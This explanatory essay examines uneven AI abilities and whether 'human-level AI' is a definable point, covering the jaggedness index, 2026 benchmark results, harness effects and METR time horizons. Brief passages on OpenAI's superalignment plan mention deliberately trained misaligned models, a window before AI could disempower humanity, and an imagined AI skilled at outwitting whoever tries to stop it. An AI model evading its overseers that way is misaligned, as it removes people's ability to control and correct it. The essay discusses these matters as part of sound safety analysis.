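# Uneven AI abilities and whether "human-level AI" marks a definable point

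## What does "human-level AI" mean, and which plans depend on it?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what a person can do. The phrase appears in forecasts, company research plans and proposals for regulation, usually as a stage that AI will reach and then pass. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, and developers then train them further to hold a conversation, write computer code or work through mathematics. Today's models fit the term badly because the same model can outdo almost everyone at a hard task and be unreliable at another that most people find easy. This unevenness matters more when developers turn a model into an AI agent, which works on a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, because one weak ability can spoil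 a long task that the model had nearly finished.

### Which people, and which tasks

Even without that unevenness, the phrase "human-level AI" is loose. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, defines it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. The group then asks whether a machine would count if it matched a person but cost ten billion dollars a year to run. Such a machine might still acquire resources illicitly, but it would hardly affect the labour market. The group also asks whether AI would count if it replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. Two surveys of AI researchers, in 2016 and 2022, used a stricter test that requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could do most of the world's work and still fail that test for years because of a few unusual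 tasks.

The comparison also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of the people the AI is compared with. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, identify two main candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. In chess the choice makes no difference. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an online essay, gives Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) of about 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best player and 3700 for the best programs. Its other example is CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia, which beat three of the four radiologists in its study. CheXNet was far better than most adults, who cannot read a chest X-ray at all, but worse than the best of the four radiologists. A different four might have given a different ranking.

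"Human level" therefore has a definite meaning only when it refers to performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Several such comparisons, kept separate rather than averaged, form a capability profile, which shows a system's level of performance on each of a set of abilities. People have uneven profiles too. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system "jagged" only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern, so a system that beat people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged.

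Averaging does less harm with people. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a human's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, and that this does not hold for AI. Exams rely on that link, as well as on unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet.

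Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people, which tasks and how many. Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level on essentially every cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people.

### A line with a human mark on it

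"Further on" suggests that all minds sit on one line and that AI moves along it. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, complained that people draw this line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that on the scale that matters for AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all close together near the left, and the line continues far to the right. His reason was that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by what he calls "engine tweaks".

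Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. A reader of the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias raised a more basic doubt, refusing to treat intelligence as something a single number can express. Another reader, trying to support Yudkowsky, added that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The remark mostly shows that shared anatomy is a poor measure of intelligence, since it would place mice next to Einstein.

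The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the line a starring role in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets out the stages. Machine intelligence passes human level. It then reaches "crossover", where the AI itself does most of the work of improving the AI, later equals the whole of human civilisation, and ends at strong superintelligence. Bostrom models the speed of the climb with an equation:

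rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise at human level, because success attracts money and attention, and to rise faster after crossover, when the AI's own growing ability feeds back into the work. He expects difficulty to hold steady or fall. The rate of improvement is effort divided by difficulty, so it would increase. Bostrom therefore thinks getting from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades. Grace thinks the argument fails in its early part, which requires either explosive growth before crossover or a crossover that is already close.

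Bostrom expressed the same idea in a talk quoted by CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He said that "the train doesn't stop at humanville station" and described AI climbing for many years to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and moments later surpassing the physicist Ed Witten.

If that is right, human level is a real point, and AI spends very little time there. But this account requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because only a quantity can have a rate of change. A commenter on Grace's summary raised a possible problem with this. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast could learn a great deal quickly once it had the internet. The commenter asked why it would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Language models developed in roughly this way, taking in more text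 than any person could read in a lifetime while they were still poor at many things that people do without effort.

### Moravec's upside-down ranking

Roboticists had met this problem long before. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec judged the average computer of the day to be a million times better than a human at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at seeing, moving through a cluttered world and common sense. He described a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

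People now call this Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard can be easy for a machine, and vice versa. The particular ranking is out of date (the chess ratings above are far from equal), but how hard a task is for people is still a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also described an alternative to the single line, a "landscape of human competence" in which height stands for difficulty for computers and a rising sea for what computers can do. On his 1991 figures, arithmetic was deep underwater, chess was at the shoreline, and walking across a room was up in the mountains. The sea does eventually cover the last peak, but by then most of the land has long been underwater. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that if "human-level" is defined as being at least as good as a human at every skill, the first machine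 to qualify will be much better than a human at many of them, and may look "very super-human".

Some writers would drop the phrase for this reason. The online discussion *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* includes a complaint that the phrase suggests a single kind of ability with a threshold where everything changes, and puts that threshold at a level that does not determine much. A defender replied that the term is still useful for imagined systems that are neither obviously below people nor obviously above them across all abilities, but conceded that no such system may ever exist.

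### Where "jagged" comes from

The current word for this unevenness, "jagged", comes from an experiment on management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with the Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and released a first version of their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, that September. The experiment is now dated, but its details still matter because people often cite it for more than it supports.

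The 758 consultants first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then gave some no AI, some GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), and the rest GPT-4 and a short course on prompting it. About half of the consultants, 385 people, worked on inventing and launching a new shoe, a job with 18 parts, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could handle such work from simple instructions. Those with AI finished 12.2% more of the parts and worked 25.1% faster than those without. On a ten-point scale, human graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.4, those with GPT-4 5.7, and those who also took the course 5.9.

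The other 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, which held details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting course. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations better argued, even when they were wrong.

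Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the boundary between the two kinds of work as a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it. The losses are real, but they come from one task, which the researchers designed and pretested so that GPT-4 would go wrong on it without careful guidance. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed in ordinary consulting work and that skilled people did not spot them, but not how common they were. It also measured people using AI rather than the AI alone, and some of the drop reflects consultants trusting a fluent answer.

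The frontier has moved a great deal since. The same paper mentions basic mathematics as a surprising weakness of some language models. Ethan Mollick, one of its authors, wrote in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, late 2025) that mathematics had been "famously outside the frontier until recently" and that AI was now really good at it. Mitchell lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing open problems. Mollick thought memory had improved much less, because a language model did not permanently learn from new tasks. The word "jagged" has spread well beyond consulting, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has used the phrase "artificial jagged intelligence".

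### Plans with a human-level stage in them

The meaning of "human level" matters in practice because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, based a plan on it. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) dealt with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour. OpenAI expected those methods to fail for superintelligence, because people will not be able to reliably judge the behaviour of systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it align superintelligence step by step.

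OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and gave itself four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The first automated researcher would need checking too, so OpenAI proposed to use AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

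In this plan, a "roughly human-level" researcher must be good enough to make progress on a problem people have not yet solved, but close enough to human ability that people can still check its work. If ability were a single scale, one range on it could meet both requirements. Whether an AI with uneven abilities could meet both is much less clear. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when an AI first reaches human level on all the skills a task requires, it will already be well past human level on some of them. For example, an automated researcher whose weakest research skill has only just become adequate might write code faster than any team could review it.

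The ambition behind "human-level AI" has outlasted the term. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI aimed to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. This goal describes what the system would do without comparing it to people. Some hope that AI that helps build its successors could also produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the same process.

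These plans depend on a safe-use window, the period in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The window has to exist and last long enough for the safety work to get done.

An uneven profile of abilities puts both in doubt. AI Impacts warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies as human-level. A commenter on Grace's summary imagined an AI that excels only at something like warfare or financial trading, and at outwitting whoever tries to stop it. This raises the questions of whether AI becomes "human-level" at any point definite enough to plan around, and whether it could become dangerous before then.

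## How uneven are the abilities of current AI systems?

Much of the discussion of jaggedness relies on pairs of anecdotes, such as a model proving a theorem and then miscounting the coffee mugs in a photograph. Determining whether one model is more uneven than another, or whether the unevenness is shrinking, requires a numerical measure. Morris and colleagues proposed one, the jaggedness index, in January 2026.

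### The jaggedness index

The calculation begins with a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues say can come from three sources. The first is psychologists' division of human cognition into ten to twenty broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, which makes a short and fairly principled list. The second is practical skills such as writing and coding, which mean more to users but are very numerous (one European catalogue has about 14,000). The third is the mix of tasks people give to AI in practice, which changes as the economy does. The evaluator must also choose a human baseline.

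The next step puts all the scores on one scale by turning each into a z-score:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's own scores spread around their average, so a z-score of 2 means that the model is two such spreads above the average person in the baseline group. Some z-scores would be enormous, because computers are vastly better than people at certain tasks, and one huge value would swamp the rest. The formula therefore clips them at a limit, C:

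clipped z = max(−C, min(C, z))

Anything above C counts as C, and anything below −C counts as −C. The paper uses C = 3 as its example, which is close to the level of the best person in a thousand. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

J = square root of the average of (clipped z − mean clipped z)²

J ranges from 0 (no jaggedness) to C. A system that trails people by the same margin on every task still scores 0.

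Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. The first test is the 2025 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics competition for American school students. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The second test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model got 41%, which gives −1.02. The mean of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49. Each score is about 1.50 away from that mean, so J = 1.50. (With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between them.)

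Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 on the mathematics and 75% on the puzzles. Its z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and J drops to 0.91. It is better at both, and its abilities are more even because it gained much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics exam, where its predecessor had already earned most of the marks.

### How the choices change the answer

Morris and colleagues present the two-task example as an illustration of their method and leave the measurement of real systems to later research. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model. Reworking the example under different assumptions shows how much the result depends on the initial choices.

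| Version of the example | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published (C = 3) | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Clip at C = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Compare the mathematics with typical adults, assuming both models reach the limit of 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Add an imaginary third task on which both models have a z-score of −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 |

In the last row, adding one weakness that neither model has fixed turns a clear fall in jaggedness into a slight rise. Any finding that AI is becoming smoother or more jagged therefore depends partly on which tasks the list includes.

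The third row points to an inconsistency in the published example's baselines. The AIME average comes from students who qualified by doing well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle average comes from a much more general group. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so compared with them, both models would look far stronger at mathematics and more uneven overall.

Each test's maximum score also limits how high a z-score can go, which adds a second, implicit clip. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A system with full marks on both would therefore have J = 0.47, even though neither test could detect any weakness in it.

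Poorly chosen test tasks can hide a gap in a system's abilities. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, a game in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards that it had never seen. But it failed on a board one move from completion. It also failed on a board that was already solved, making a few moves and then trying to slide a tile that could not move. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Random scrambling almost never produces an easy board (about one in three million is within twenty moves of the solution), so the model would have kept scoring nearly 100% on random tests.

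### Where the models are strongest

There is no common set of tasks and baselines for late-2026 models, so readers must piece together the models' strengths and weaknesses from separate tests, many of which have no human score for comparison. Even so, the models' greatest strengths are clear.

Mathematics is the clearest example of a strength. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of research-level problems. AI agents have also solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carries a million-dollar prize. In some cases the people prompting the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

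These results do not all come from one model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. Combining the best results of several models makes AI abilities look less uneven than those of any single model.

Physics provides a more detailed example of a peak in AI ability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. The problems were meant to resemble those in current research and to have answers that nobody could look up or guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. One problem was to calculate a quantity for a type of black hole in four dimensions. The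 natural route is to find a 2020 paper that did a similar calculation in five dimensions, rework its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they are badly behaved. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

The researchers gave these problems to five AI agents without hints. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, got 46, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34. Two models with freely downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21. Gemini and GLM failed the black-hole problem by copying the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have spotted. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more errors, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own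 solutions, and in every such case the model had been right.

In a second round of the same experiment, the agents had no web search, but GPT-6 Astra and Opus still solved 46 problems each. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers that a human would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

These results are remarkable, but they cover only what the authors call "turn-the-crank" physics research, which extends a known result by known techniques. The marking depended only on the final answer, each agent had a single attempt, and some of the experts had used AI in preparing their solutions.

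Scores are lower on other kinds of theoretical physics problem. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems that involve deriving a published result and 43 that involve working out what follows when a theory's assumptions change. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the first group and, without outside material, between 19% and 74% of the second. Zhang and colleagues marked the steps as well as the answers and repeatedly found conceptual errors and missing arguments. Some of the gap between these scores and GPT-6 Astra's 98% may come from differences between the models, but it would be rash to treat 98% as any model's score for theoretical physics as a whole.

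Coding is another strength, though the evidence is more scattered. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) had GPT-6 Astra turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D game. The model had to decide what every place and monster looked like. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rebuilt the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books and marked each placement as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick thinks both models can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

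Scores on formal tests look lower. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of hard tasks in a command-line interface, and at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The gap between these scores and the 98% in mathematics does not by itself show that abilities are uneven, because a test's designers decide how hard it is. If skilled people would score 30% on Terminal-Bench, then 57.9% would be a relative strength. The index starts from human scores for this reason.

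### Easy questions, asked more than once

The most useful source on the weaknesses of current AI systems is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers designed around embarrassing mistakes. It has 544 questions that people find straightforward. One shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

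The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. This lets the researchers measure separately whether a model can do a task and whether it does so every time, which an ordinary score combines. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Given several chances, they got every family right at least once. But when Kelly and colleagues counted a family only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the share of families it got right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time.

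Arithmetic explains part of the drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The strict score reflects what a user experiences when the same small job comes up repeatedly, but it is not evidence of a new defect.

The exam cannot show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because of how the researchers chose its questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if it had "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd next to the model's other abilities. The true failure rate on easy questions is presumably lower. The five models dated from May and June 2026 or earlier. By November the leading models were getting nearly all of the questions right on one try, so many of these particular gaps had closed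 within about six months.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

More demanding visual tests show how large this gap can be. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested people and models on 17 kinds of task that involve scanning an image carefully, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a strong coder, solved 3.5%. Newer models may well do better, and three people are too few for a solid human baseline.

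The result also shows that clipping can hide large improvements. The three people scored within a few points of one another, so GPT-5.5 was roughly fifty human standard deviations below them. The jaggedness index would clip both this score and a score of 85% to −3, so a model could go from failing nearly everything to getting most of it right without any change in its J.

Ability is uneven even within vision. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) splits vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them and tied for first in three more, but was behind the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. All the models counted poorly, scoring between 4.6% and 27.5%, and in an earlier round 62% of the counting items were not solved by any model. Yet the best models can usually count mugs in *Humanity's First Exam*. Whether a model can count depends on how many objects there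 are, how they overlap, and who chose the pictures.

Consistency also separates strong models from weaker ones. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on four decades of satellite images, gave each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on only 13. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100. The strongest model more often failed a question every time than only some of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, the leading models could do every task at least once. The difference suggests that repeating a question catches some kinds of failure and misses others.

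### The software around the model

A score also depends, sometimes heavily, on the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It is a successor to the visual puzzles in the Gemini example. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. That run cost about $26,000. The model scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

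OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Its score tripled when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on "compaction", which condenses a long record so that the model can go on working from it. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

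The 99.9% score depends on both the model and the harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness alone. According to AGI Society, the second harness preserved the model's own reasoning, which is closer to letting people remember what they worked out a minute ago than to telling them the answer. The model still had to play the games, and it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats every company's model alike, while the second comes closer to showing what a developer could get out of this one. The choice of harness determines whether a capability profile shows exploring an unfamiliar environment as a middling ability or one of the model's strongest.

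Giving a model tools can also lower its score. In the physics experiment, GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search and 21 with it, mainly because one early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. With search, Opus failed a problem it had solved offline, because it took its starting data from a paper it found, although the question specified different data. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their index compares models and people without tools, although in practice both have calculators and search engines.

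*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by December, again with the special harness. ARC Prize cautions against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, called the model impressive. But he expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to run into "loads of problems" with open-ended work in the real world.

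### Taste and judgment

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) now finds the gaps in open-ended work. He had early access to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and gave it a series of large, loosely worded jobs. He writes that the jaggedness in these tests is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (confident inventions), which makes it harder to describe.

One job was to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

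Another task was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped the test before any customers were involved, partly because some of the systems the plan relied on did not exist yet, so it did not show whether Fable could run the business it had planned.

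The third job shows the new kind of gap best. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a famously demanding literature course with 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick wanted a website that would recreate it in an enjoyable way. Fable researched the course, wrote a piece on each of the 35 major works, and annotated the poems with Auden's own published comments. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After a complaint, Fable produced something childish that involved ringing bells. When it had to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them by itself.

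Mollick is unsure whether this is a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. His doubt is reasonable, because these are one user's trials, with no scoring scheme and no human designer given the same vague brief, who might also have needed two rounds of complaints. AI systems also still make simple errors, and *Humanity's First Exam*, which came out two weeks later, found plenty in pictures. Mollick's account fits best for text and code, where obvious blunders have become rare enough for subtler faults to stand out.

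The physicists noticed something similar. A calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has found a question worth asking and put it in a form that can be worked out. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a related one that is easier and equally interesting. Agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The physicists add that they cannot quantify any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

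Taste is hard to include in the jaggedness index because it has no answer key, and the index needs a score, a human average and a spread. Experts can do the marking instead, as in *EuroExec* (2026), an August test on the sort of decisions that European executives face. The models ranked in much the same order under all three of its evaluation methods, and human experts came out well ahead under each. Even the leading models solved barely half of the easiest questions. Fable 5 came first overall but second on the hardest questions. A model that falls well short of the qualified experts in this comparison might still do better on executive decisions than most adults.

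## Are AI systems still weak at long-horizon planning?

The leading AI agents can now finish software projects that would take an expert about a week, if the work has a clear specification and an automatic check. Most jobs lack that combination, and on ordinary paid work the same agents still fail more often than they succeed. People who argue that current AI is far from matching humans, or from posing much danger, often point to its weakness at long-horizon planning. They say a model may prove theorems but cannot stay on track in a job that lasts more than an hour or two. That was roughly true in early 2025, but it no longer holds for software work of this kind.

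"Long-horizon planning" covers several abilities. An agent has to pursue its goal over hundreds of steps, notice and correct its own errors, and remember what it learned in earlier sessions. Some jobs give feedback late, as when a shop finds out after a season that it stocked the wrong things. Others involve opponents who respond to the plan. Existing tests mostly measure persistence and error correction, and there is much less evidence about memory, late feedback and opponents.

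### Timing the work on people

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. To time the tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A review on the blog emptysqua.re adds that the humans earned extra for speed or success and were counted as failing if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would.

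Each agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length, t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) obtains the 80% horizon from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 would still finish a ten-hour task almost one time in four.

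The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a person who already knew the code could do METR's "two-hour" tasks in less time.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached about 110 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time was the same, at 196 days.

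The individual values became much less certain as they grew. In a January list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the values were uncertain because the task set had few very long tasks, the best models were solving most of the set, and the times for long tasks were more often guesses than measurements. In May, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

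It then added longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, at the top of that range.

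"A week" is a loose figure, since most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of tasks matters even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems, puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's value for the same model.

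A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent acceleration in time horizons around 2024 may come from models passing through this easier range. The rapid growth in 2026 cannot, because the leading models were already beyond it.

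### Why small errors need not ruin a long task

There is a simple argument that long tasks should stay out of reach. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The same calculation also shows how much a small gain in reliability is worth:

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
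|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

If an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can manage tasks ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps, but it would go from usually failing a 100-step job to usually finishing it.

The calculation treats every error as fatal, but many can be fixed. A programmer who mistypes a variable name, for example, can correct the typo after the program crashes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but later repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt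 to mistakes.

Independence can also fail in the other direction, because an unnoticed early error makes later steps wrong too, as GLM 5.3's sign error did in the physics experiment.

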